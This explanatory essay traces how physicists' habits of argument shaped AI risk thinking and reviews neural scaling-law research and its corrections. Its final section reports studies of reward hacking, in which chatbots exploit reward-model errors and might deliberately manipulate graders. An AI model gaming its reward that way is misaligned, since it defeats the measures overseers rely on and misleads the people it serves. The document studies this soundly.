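# What physicists' habits of argument brought to AI risk thinking, and what they distorted

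## Which habits of argument did physicists bring to AI risk?

AI risk is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm, including human extinction. Many of its arguments concern machines that don't exist yet, so there is little direct evidence, and writers have relied on methods from older sciences, notably physics. Physicists helped found two of the field's best-known institutes and one of the leading AI companies, and their ways of arguing now appear across the literature. These include fitting laws to data, deriving limits from thermodynamics, making estimates accurate to within a factor of ten, and drawing inferences from our place in the cosmos.

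Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. A badly aligned system need not lead to loss of control, since its operators may notice the fault and switch it off. A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The number is that person's degree of belief, though the notation, which comes from probability theory, makes it look like a quantity in an equation.

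### The people

The astrophysicist Martin Rees was early to write about AI risk. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100 and listed intelligent machines as one danger among many. In 2012 he founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with Jaan Tallinn and the philosopher Huw Price. Tallinn made his name as the founding engineer of Skype, but according to the Faraday Institute's *Jaan Tallinn*, he has a degree in theoretical physics and wrote his thesis on crossing interstellar distances through warps in space-time.

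AI became the main subject of the public warnings in May 2014, when *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, by Stephen Hawking and three co-authors. They warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Hawking was a theorist of gravity at Cambridge. Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark were physics professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Wilczek had won a Nobel Prize for work on the strong nuclear force. The fourth author, Stuart Russell, was a computer scientist at Berkeley whose first degree was in physics. The four wrote that AI's short-term effect depends on who controls it, and its long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all". Moss (2014), announcing the article at Cambridge, noted that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell all sat on the advisory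 board of the centre there.

That same month Tegmark and others launched the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training systems larger than GPT-4. The institute's *Our history* gives both dates. Tegmark has a physics doctorate from Berkeley, according to the World Science Festival's *Max Tegmark*. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, is a cosmologist who received his doctorate in astronomy from Harvard in 2000, according to his *About* page. He also helped create Metaculus, a website for forecasts about science and technology, according to the institute's *Anthony Aguirre*. Of the five board members listed in the institute's *Our people*, three (Tegmark, Aguirre and Tallinn) trained in physics or astronomy.

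Other physicists joined AI laboratories. Dario Amodei took a physics doctorate at Princeton, where he modelled neural circuits using statistical mechanics, which derives the bulk behaviour of matter from the average behaviour of its particles, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Dario Amodei, PhD*. He joined OpenAI in 2016. Jared Kaplan has a Harvard doctorate and spent fifteen years as an academic theorist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*. He turned to AI only around 2019. Samuel McCandlish began his doctorate at Stanford in 2012, and his short profile from that year, *Samuel Russel McCandlish* (McCandlish, 2012), listed his interests as elementary particles, string theory, gravity and the early universe. All three were among the seven researchers who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (roughly, "Today's AI bosses all studied physics"; 周,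 2026) repeats Amodei's remark that many of the group were current or former physicists and had known one another through physics.

The most recent arrivals are theorists who want to explain how AI systems work. Dan Roberts, who has a physics doctorate from MIT, co-wrote a book that applies the methods of statistical physics to neural networks and then joined OpenAI. Adam Jermyn went from a doctorate in astronomy to Anthropic; the Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* describes a career spent on scaling relations in one field after another. Steven Byrnes, another physics PhD, works directly on the safety of brain-like AI. Not all of them would call their work safety research. Roberts wants to understand networks, and both safety researchers and people trying to build larger networks need that understanding.

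### How far the habits belong to physicists

Many of the people who shaped the debate about AI risk were not physicists. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did more than any other to set the terms of the debate, is a philosopher, though he also studied some physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was arguing that AI could kill everyone years before Hawking took up the subject, has no university degree. Many of the forecasters who put dates and probabilities on advanced AI came from computer science, economics or philosophy. Even the 2014 article took its central idea from outside physics. Hawking and his co-authors credited the idea that machines could repeatedly improve their own design to Irving Good, a mathematician, and the word "singularity" to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician who wrote science fiction.

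People in other fields use these methods too. Economists fit growth curves with two or three parameters, and engineers estimate a load roughly and then add a safety margin. The subject here is therefore a style of reasoning that physics teaches unusually thoroughly but that many people learn elsewhere. Whether an argument came from a physicist has no bearing on whether it is right.

### The habits, with an example of each

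Kepler's third law of planetary motion is about as pure a case as there is of a law with few parameters. The length of a planet's year grows as the 3/2 power of its distance from the Sun. Jupiter orbits 5.2 times as far out as the Earth; raise 5.2 to the power 1.5 and the result is 11.9, which is Jupiter's year measured in ours. The same exponent works for every other planet. A relation of this form,

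$$y = a\,x^{k},$$

is a power law. On logarithmic axes, where equal steps stand for equal factors, it plots as a straight line with slope *k*. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude.

Greenspan's *Is AI Physical?*, an essay on whether physics can serve as a tool for studying AI, explains why physicists prefer such laws by comparing Kepler with Ptolemy. Ptolemy's system carried the planets on epicycles, which are circles that move along other circles. Greenspan says the two systems predicted equally well, though Kepler's tables were much more accurate. Enough epicycles can imitate almost any path, so a close fit is weak evidence that the planets really move that way. Kepler's laws allowed little adjustment, and they still fitted when Newton introduced a theory of gravity.

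Kaplan applied this habit to neural networks almost unchanged. In *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, a talk to young company founders, Kaplan (2025) traced his work on scaling laws (fitted formulas that link an AI system's performance to its size, data or computing power) to "the dumbest possible question". People in the 2010s said that big data mattered, so he asked how big, and how much it helped. "As a physicist, that's what you're trained to do," he said. When AI researchers told him that learning converged exponentially, he asked if they were sure, and whether it might be a power law.

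The cost of reducing a system's error depends heavily on how the error falls as computing increases. If the error halves with every extra million dollars of computing, three million dollars more will cut it to an eighth. If it instead halves with every *tenfold* increase in computing, which is a power law, cutting it to an eighth takes a thousand times the computing. More computing helps in both cases, so knowing only that it helps isn't enough to estimate the cost.

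When an interviewer asked Kaplan what evidence would convince him that the scaling curve was bending, he replied that it would take a lot. He said he mostly used scaling laws to diagnose whether a training run was broken, and that over five years, whenever scaling had seemed to fail, the cause had been a mistake in the training. Physicists treat the conservation of energy the same way. If a student's experiment appears to violate it, the teacher checks the apparatus. But energy conservation has held up for more than a century in every branch of physics, while the scaling curve was first fitted in 2019. Researchers who blame every departure from the law on experimental error will also take longer to recognise a real one.

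Bounds call for a different kind of care, because a bound can be certain and still be too far from the actual value to be useful. A bound is a limit that a quantity cannot pass, while an estimate is a judgement of what the quantity is. No spacecraft can travel faster than light, and Mars at its closest is about 55 million kilometres from Earth, so the crossing must take at least three minutes. Real spacecraft take about seven months, roughly a hundred thousand times as long, so the bound doesn't help anyone plan a mission.

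Hawking and his co-authors argued from the absence of a limit, writing that no physical law prevents particles from forming arrangements that compute better than human brains do. This is a strong answer to people who thought such machines impossible, but it leaves open whether anyone will build one, how soon, and how it would behave, and the article's urgency depends on those points. Greenspan suggests that physics might also provide limits on what anyone can predict about an AI system. She draws on the no-go theorem, a proof that something cannot be done, and gives the example that nobody can list every way an AI agent might act in the world, because small differences at the start grow into large ones. She offers this as an analogy and proves no theorem, but if it holds, it limits how much confidence any test could justify in such a system.

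The best-known order-of-magnitude estimate dates from July 1945. As the blast wave from the first atomic bomb reached the observers' camp, Enrico Fermi dropped scraps of paper, saw them land about two and a half metres away, and estimated the explosion at ten thousand tons of TNT. Later measurements gave a little over twenty thousand. A Fermi estimate, as it is now called, multiplies several guessed factors in the hope that the high and low guesses will partly cancel. Physicists get comfortable with such rough calculations. Roberts jokes, in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, that physics has only the numbers zero, one and infinity, and Greenspan credits physicists with an intuition for when three counts as large. That intuition comes from practice on problems whose answers somebody later checks, and nobody can check an estimate of the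 chance of human extinction that way.

Allowing for observer bias means asking how the evidence reached the observer. At the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, detectors register up to thirty million collisions a second, and the first electronic filter keeps about one in four thousand. Smidt (2026) explains in *Physics Is Different* that the filter could discard anything its designers failed to imagine, so the experiments also store a small random sample of the collisions that the filters would have rejected. Arguments about extinction face a similar filter, called an observation selection effect. Only places where life has survived have observers who can ask how often life survives, and those observers cannot take a random sample of the places where it died out.

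Roberts uses the ideal gas law to illustrate the habit of replacing a messy system with a simple model. The law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas as though its molecules were points that never attract one another. Real molecules have size and do attract. "It's ideal because it's wrong," he says. The law is safe to use because physicists can derive it from the motion of the molecules and so work out when it will fail and by how much. Roberts believes a similar theory of neural networks is within reach. Greenspan is warier. She warns that theorists tend to overvalue simplicity and see a bell curve in everything, and that simplified assumptions may break down in real AI systems, which depend on messy web data and undisclosed engineering. She also raises the possibility that the tricks of physics work in physics only because so much existing physics supports them.

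The remaining habit is to calculate the risk of a catastrophe before doing something that might cause it. In 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State switched on a machine for colliding gold nuclei, its director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, whether the collisions could destroy the Earth. Much of their case for safety was that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays striking it at comparable energies. The panel could rely on well-tested laws and a natural experiment that had already run, but so far neither is available for advanced AI.

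### Three questions for every case

Greenspan describes physics as a scientific culture with its own standards, idiosyncrasies and historical baggage. She thinks its balance of rigour and rough estimation is a good first approximation to how AI safety researchers should think, but she also warns against letting any one discipline decide too early what counts as good science in a field that hasn't settled its methods. Both views are reasonable in general, but they aren't enough to judge a particular argument. For that, it helps to ask what someone measured, what they assumed, and what they used the resulting number to decide.

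Kaplan and his colleagues measured the performance of AI models across many orders of magnitude of computing power and found a trend that fit the data closely. The measurement was strong, but they then made two doubtful assumptions. They assumed that a trend that had held over such a wide range would continue, and that better scores on the measured quantity meant a more intelligent machine. On that basis, they decided that it was worth building much larger systems.

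Rees did not base his even odds on an observed frequency, since nobody has been able to count how many civilisations survive such a century. He assumed that one number could sum up his judgement of many unrelated dangers. But he used it to argue that the dangers deserved far more attention, and thirty per cent would have served that purpose as well as fifty. A government using the figure to choose between two safety programmes would have more trouble, because a shift of ten points might reverse the choice and no existing measurement could show which value was right.

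## What did the search for simple laws find in neural networks?

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gave a numerical answer to Kaplan's question about how much size helps. The team trained a large family of language models at OpenAI and measured how well each one predicted text. Amodei guided the project.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its error at that point is −ln *p*. Its loss is the average of this error over text it was not trained on. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in seven.

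### The fit of 2020

The training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and at least a few readers had endorsed. Kaplan and colleagues varied the amount of it from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They varied the size of the model from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They also changed the model's proportions, and found that these hardly mattered: the ratio of width to depth could change by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss. That left three quantities, the number of parameters *N*, the number of training tokens *D* and the amount of computing *C*. When the other two were plentiful, the loss *L* followed a power law in each:

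$$L(N)=\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076},\qquad L(D)=\left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095},\qquad L(C)=\left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}.$$

The constants with the subscript *c* depend on how the researchers split the text into tokens, so only the exponents are of general interest. The fits held across eight orders of magnitude in compute and six in model size, but only a little more than two in data.

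Progress is slow with an exponent of 0.05. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times the computing. But the colleagues who had told Kaplan to expect an exponential were wrong. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) fitted both kinds of curve to small models in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*. As they varied the data, the power law's squared errors were 50 to 100 times smaller than the best exponential's.

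Researchers used the laws to decide how to divide a training budget between model size and data. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so the same budget can train a large model briefly or a small one for longer. Kaplan and colleagues found that, as compute *C* increased, the best model size grew as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of data only as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. Later in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on the same number of tokens.

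Kaplan and colleagues also worked out where their laws had to fail. Their recipe adds data so slowly that the computing law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions meet near a trillion parameters and 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, give or take a factor of ten. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but less than two years later, Gopher's training used 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

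### The correction

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reexamined how to divide the computing budget between model size and training data. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best model size in three ways: by picking out the best run at each level of computing, by holding computing fixed and finding the size with the lowest loss, and by fitting a formula to all the results. The exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, well below the earlier 0.73.

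A developer who had 1,000 times more computing and followed Kaplan's exponent would train a model 155 times larger on six or seven times more text. With an exponent of 0.5, the developer would make both the model and the text 32 times larger, so the model would be about a fifth the size of the one based on Kaplan's exponent.

Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their recommendation by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computing as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla also took less computing to run. This is strong evidence because they made the prediction before training Chinchilla, which was several times larger than any model in their fit, though it was only one comparison.

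Their third method used a formula with an extra constant:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*E* is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can foresee every word that another person will write. The second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite training. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their curves had to level off, but they saw no sign of it in their data and left *E* out. Leaving it out makes a large difference to the exponents. Pearce and Song (2024) point out in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* that Kaplan's unadjusted exponent for compute was 0.057, while Hoffmann's data give 0.178 for the part of the loss above *E*.

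### Why the first exponent was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as training goes on. Kaplan's team used one long schedule for every run, so a short run stopped while the rate was still high and looked worse than it would have with a schedule matched to its length.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs. They first reproduced Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which he had adjusted to 0.73 to account for batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates). Then they corrected the method step by step, on two collections of web text.

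| Method | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also counting the final layer's computing | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, at a constant learning rate | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The final layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for some 50,000 possible tokens. Leaving it out understates the computing by about 10 per cent in the larger models and by about 90 per cent in the smallest. Kaplan's team also used a fixed length for the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate climbs, and for small models it lasted about as long as their entire ideal training run. These mistakes distorted the small models' results most, which changed the slope of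 the line. Hoffmann and colleagues had the right exponent, but the learning-rate schedule, which they blamed for the gap between their exponent and Kaplan's, accounted for only 0.03 of it.

Pearce and Song reached a similar diagnosis by simulation. They took Hoffmann's formula, restricted it to models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and left the parameters that encode the vocabulary out of the count, as Kaplan had. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78. They also showed that when parameters are counted this way, the relation between compute and the best model size isn't a power law, though it looks like one over a limited range.

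On OpenWebText2, a straight line fitted to the points explained 99.8 per cent of the variation both before any correction and after all of them. So nobody could have told from the quality of the fit that the uncorrected slope was wrong. Researchers found the mistake by training larger models and by checking what they had counted.

### Hoffmann's error bars

The correction was also flawed. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the third method used by Hoffmann and colleagues. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 points from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. Hoffmann's team had reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Error bars shrink with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval that narrow would have needed over 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's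 team had probably done fewer than 500.

One of the lead authors confirmed that the program used to find the best-fitting constants had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them. The team had also used this program to estimate the uncertainty, by refitting many random samples of the data. Each refit stopped close to where it started, so the answers barely differed and the estimates looked more precise than the evidence allowed. A realistic interval is about fifty times wider.

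The faulty constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, though the team had trained it on 20. The corrected fit gives an exponent of 0.51 and a ratio of about 20, in line with the other two methods. The main recommendation still held because the team had reached it by three methods and only one was faulty.

The corrected constants also change the estimate of how far extra computing can reduce the loss. They put the floor *E* at 1.82 and Chinchilla's loss at about 1.97, so improvements can remove at most 0.16. Ten times the computing, used well, would remove about a third of that, reducing the total loss by less than 3 per cent, compared with the 11 per cent that Kaplan's formula predicts.

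### Explaining the exponent

Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law and hoped somebody would find a theory that explained them, as statistical mechanics explains the gas law. The first caveat they listed was that no such theory existed, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed one a few months later. Suppose that a network has to learn a smooth function of *d* variables. It divides the space of possible inputs into small cubes with sides of length *s*, and the number of cubes it can afford is roughly its number of parameters. Since *N* = *s*<sup>−*d*</sup>, the side shrinks as *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>. Inside each cube the network approximates the function by a flat surface, and the error of a flat approximation to a smooth curve grows as *s*<sup>2</sup>. The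 loss goes as the square of the error, so

$$L\propto s^{4}\propto N^{-4/d}.$$

The more dimensions the data have, the more slowly performance improves with size. The number of dimensions, *d*, counts the independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. For example, photographs of one head turning from left to right may each contain millions of pixels, but only the angle of the head varies, so *d* is 1.

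Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory on artificial problems where they could control *d*. They built random "teacher" networks with between 2 and 19 inputs, trained other networks to imitate them, and measured the exponent and the dimension separately. The two were related almost exactly as predicted, and a simple image classifier also fitted well. The theory fitted language models poorly. An exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 inside GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. This doesn't violate the theory, which strictly requires only that the exponent be at least 4/*d*, but 4/*d* was far off as an estimate. The corrected constants suit the theory better, because it describes the loss above the floor, but they widen the mismatch. They give an exponent of 0.35, which implies only about 12 dimensions.

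Later researchers have kept the idea but changed the details. *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) derives an exponent of 2/*d* for model size, and reports that the dimension *d* predicts how loss falls as training data grows, in models trained on web pages, database code and children's stories. Those models were tiny by current standards, with 125 million parameters.

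Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, measured how fast the correlation between two tokens in a text fades with distance (exponent β), and how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as a reader sees more of the preceding text (exponent γ). More training data lets a model detect fainter correlations, so it learns to use words from further back. Together, the two measurements predict that loss falls as a power of the amount of training data, with exponent γ/(2β). This exponent is 0.325/(2 × 0.88), or 0.185, for a collection of children's stories and 0.141 for Wikipedia articles. The models they trained matched both figures without any adjustment to the predictions. But the experiments only reached models that could use a few tens of preceding tokens, and they do not show whether the result holds for commercial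 systems.

If Cagnetta and colleagues are right, the exponent depends on the text. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents instead come from the mathematics of the network and are the same for nearly any data. They put the exponent at one third for data and one third for model size, which makes it one sixth for computing. Part of their case rests on the finding by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, that language models store more features than they have dimensions. The features overlap, and the interference between them falls in inverse proportion to the model's width.

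Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether the text or the network sets the exponent. They trained models on random walks on a random graph, data with no power laws in them, and the loss still followed a power law. This suggests that power laws in language aren't needed to produce one in the loss. When they replaced real text with simpler and simpler imitations, the exponent for model size changed steadily, which Liu and Gore's theory has trouble explaining, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5, which neither theory predicts. The question matters to developers because choosing better text can make the curve steeper only if the text sets the exponent. Otherwise, better text lowers the curve without changing its slope.

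### From loss to performance on tasks

Developers and their customers care about what a model can do, which is only indirectly related to its loss. By the corrected formula, Gopher's loss was about 2.00 and Chinchilla's about 1.97, a difference of little more than 1 per cent, but Chinchilla's exam score was 7.6 percentage points higher. Nothing in the formula shows that such a small drop in loss would come with such a large rise in scores. Forecasters also underestimated how quickly scores would rise. On average, 73 of them predicted that the best score would reach 63.4 per cent by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that in March 2022.

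Kaplan and colleagues had warned that a smooth fall in the loss could hide qualitative changes in ability. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly as models grow, though how abruptly depends partly on how they are scored. More broadly, many tasks show no simple trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, pooled existing results and found that performance followed a clean linear law, after a suitable transformation, in only 39 per cent of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of this work, performance gets worse with model size on some tasks, and on others it gets worse and then improves.

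An average over all tokens loses information. In a page of worked algebra, most tokens are routine and a few decide whether the answer is right. Two models could have the same average loss while one is better at the prose and the other at the algebra. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore criticises formulas that predict performance on every task from the average loss, and replaces them with a neural network that takes in the loss on each token and the model's earlier scores. However, it is harder to judge how far beyond the data the predictions hold with a network than with a short formula.

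The choice of training text explains some of the irregularity. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) notes that models trained with the same amount of computing on different text can perform differently on the same task. The review also cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss corresponds to ability when the training text stays the same, even if the model's size and design change. So a developer who keeps the same text can make useful predictions about its own next model. Outsiders have much less basis for comparing two companies' models, because companies rarely use the same text or disclose what they used.

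### Reinforcement learning and computing at the time of use

The laws of 2020 and 2022 describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with large amounts of reinforcement learning: the model attempts problems, and training strengthens whatever led to answers that pass a check. The measure of success is then the pass rate *R*, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so a power law without a ceiling would be the wrong shape. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-shaped curve:

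$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

The pass rate starts at *R*<sub>0</sub>, reaches half of its possible gain when the amount of computing equals *C*<sub>mid</sub>, and levels off at *A*. Curves fitted to the early part of a run closely matched the final result. The same experiments showed that working only at small scale can mislead, because some training methods that looked better with little computing were worse with a lot.

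Few training runs get close to the ceiling, and far below it a simpler law fits about equally well, in which each tenfold increase in computing adds the same number of points. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that on average both laws account for over 99 per cent of the variation. Beyond the fitted data, the law with a ceiling flattens, while the simpler one climbs until it passes 100 per cent. Extrapolations in mathematics were reliable up to about twice the computing in the fitted data, and those in coding and planning tasks were less reliable. A law that holds for a factor of two lets researchers plan much less far ahead than Kaplan's, which spanned eight powers of ten. Some regularities are easier to find. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate all follow power laws in the computing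 used.

The computing a model uses after training complicates matters further. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it ignores the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that many developers now train small models far past that ratio because small models are cheaper to run. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Its score on a mathematics competition rose steadily with the logarithm of the computing it spent on each problem. A finished model therefore has no single level of ability, and a safety test that allows only brief reasoning may miss things the model could do for a user with a larger computing budget.

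### What the laws offered people worried about AI

Before 2020, people who worried about advanced AI mostly had to argue that such systems were possible. The scaling laws let them argue from a measured trend that related a model's loss to the computing used to train it. Kaplan and colleagues thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers concerned with AI risk, for comments on their drafts, and Cotra soon published a forecast of advanced AI that estimated, in powers of ten, how much computing it would take. In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had used such a trend to predict GPT-4's final loss accurately from training runs with no more than a thousandth of the computing.

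That kind of advance notice made it possible to schedule precautions. Anthropic's first policy on catastrophic risks, also from 2023, required staff to test a model for dangerous abilities each time its effective computing grew fourfold. The company tied the tests to computing because it expected ability to grow with it, but it still needed to test because no law could predict which abilities would appear. The same curves that gave warning of these systems also brought them nearer, because they helped persuade companies and investors to pay for larger models.

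Training compute was also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. Chinchilla performed much better than Gopher with no more training compute, because its designers had corrected an exponent in a scaling law. A regulator who monitored only compute would have missed the improvement.

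## Can scaling laws describe whether an AI is safe?

Researchers can measure the loss of a language model of any size because the text supplies the right answers. They have no comparable way to measure whether an AI system is honest or pursues what its users intend. A scaling law for alignment therefore has to use some other measure, and its usefulness depends on which one researchers choose.

### Over-optimising a reward

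Developers often train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. But the reward model makes mistakes, and a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them, which researchers call reward hacking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

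In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how this happens. Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a chatbot against a proxy and checked how the gold model scored the chatbot's answers.

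They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself. For both, the team measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original chatbot's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the gold score *R* followed

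$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where the constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The gold score rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls, while the proxy's own score keeps climbing. In the best-of-*n* formula the peak comes at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the gains have gone. With reinforcement learning the gains disappear at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

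As a saying, Goodhart's law doesn't specify how much optimisation is too much. These curves locate the turning point, which moved predictably. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. The chatbot's size hardly mattered. One with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, though the team compared only those two sizes.

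Gao and colleagues also tested whether their best-of-*n* formula could predict new results. They chose it using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to *n* = 60,000. This extended the range of *d* by only about 30 per cent, from about 2.4 to 3.2, because the divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. They found both formulas by trying several shapes, and the one for reinforcement learning must fail near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

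They did have an explanation for the two terms. Suppose the proxy's score is the true score plus random noise. Choosing the highest-scoring answers then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise, and the share of the apparent gain that is real equals

$$\frac{\text{variance of the true score}}{\text{variance of the true score}+\text{variance of the noise}}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. This kind of noise slows progress but never reverses it, so the fall must have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They expected a third effect in more capable systems, which might deliberately manipulate the reward model. Their models were too weak to do this, and they warned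 that the laws might no longer hold once models could.

### How far the reward curves reach

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived part of the curve from theory. They treated the quality of each possible answer as a random draw from a bell curve. The best of *n* draws lies about √(2 ln *n*) standard deviations above the average, and the KL divergence of best-of-*n* sampling is roughly ln *n*. The true reward should therefore rise with the square root of the divergence, as it does on the early part of the 2022 curves.

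They also proved that the data used to train the proxy limits the gain. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K*, the gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\;K)}.$$

When the amount of data limits the gain, doubling the gain requires quadrupling the logarithm of *M*, for example by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the gold model had 70 billion parameters and came from a different family than the proxies, and *M* ranged from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak reward and a plain logarithm explained 99.0 per cent, too close to tell them apart, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The theorem explains the rise and sets a ceiling on it, but it doesn't explain the fall. The experiments only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed chatbot had already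 written, leaving human preferences and training the chatbot to later work.

The finding that larger proxies are safer to optimise against hasn't carried over to reward models in general. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the model. The models scored the good answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, and one with 20 billion parameters did worse on most kinds of attack than others with 3 and 8 billion. Gao and colleagues had compared proxies of the same design trained on the same data, but public models differ in both, and these differences can outweigh size.

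The results on chatbot size have held up better. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against a weak grader. The larger models wrote better answers, but the share of newly credited points that a stronger panel rejected grew at a similar rate at every size. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models that handle more than text, found that size reduced hacking without eliminating it. Changing what the reward measured made more difference than size. A reward based only on outcomes still misdirected training at 32 billion parameters.

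### Whether failures are consistent

The reward curves show how much quality a chatbot loses, but not whether its failures all push in the same direction. Classic arguments about loss of control assume that they do, with a powerful system pursuing one wrong goal persistently and skilfully. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a physicist by training who now works at Anthropic, questioned that assumption in an essay on what he called the hot mess theory (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023). He pointed out that humans, apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, are often inconsistent and self-undermining, and suggested that more intelligent machines might be too.

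His evidence was a survey of 15 people. Four of them listed 60 AI models, organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked these by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well a single set of goals explained their behaviour. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank as less coherent. With so few judges and such loose definitions, the results mostly reflect the judges' impressions.

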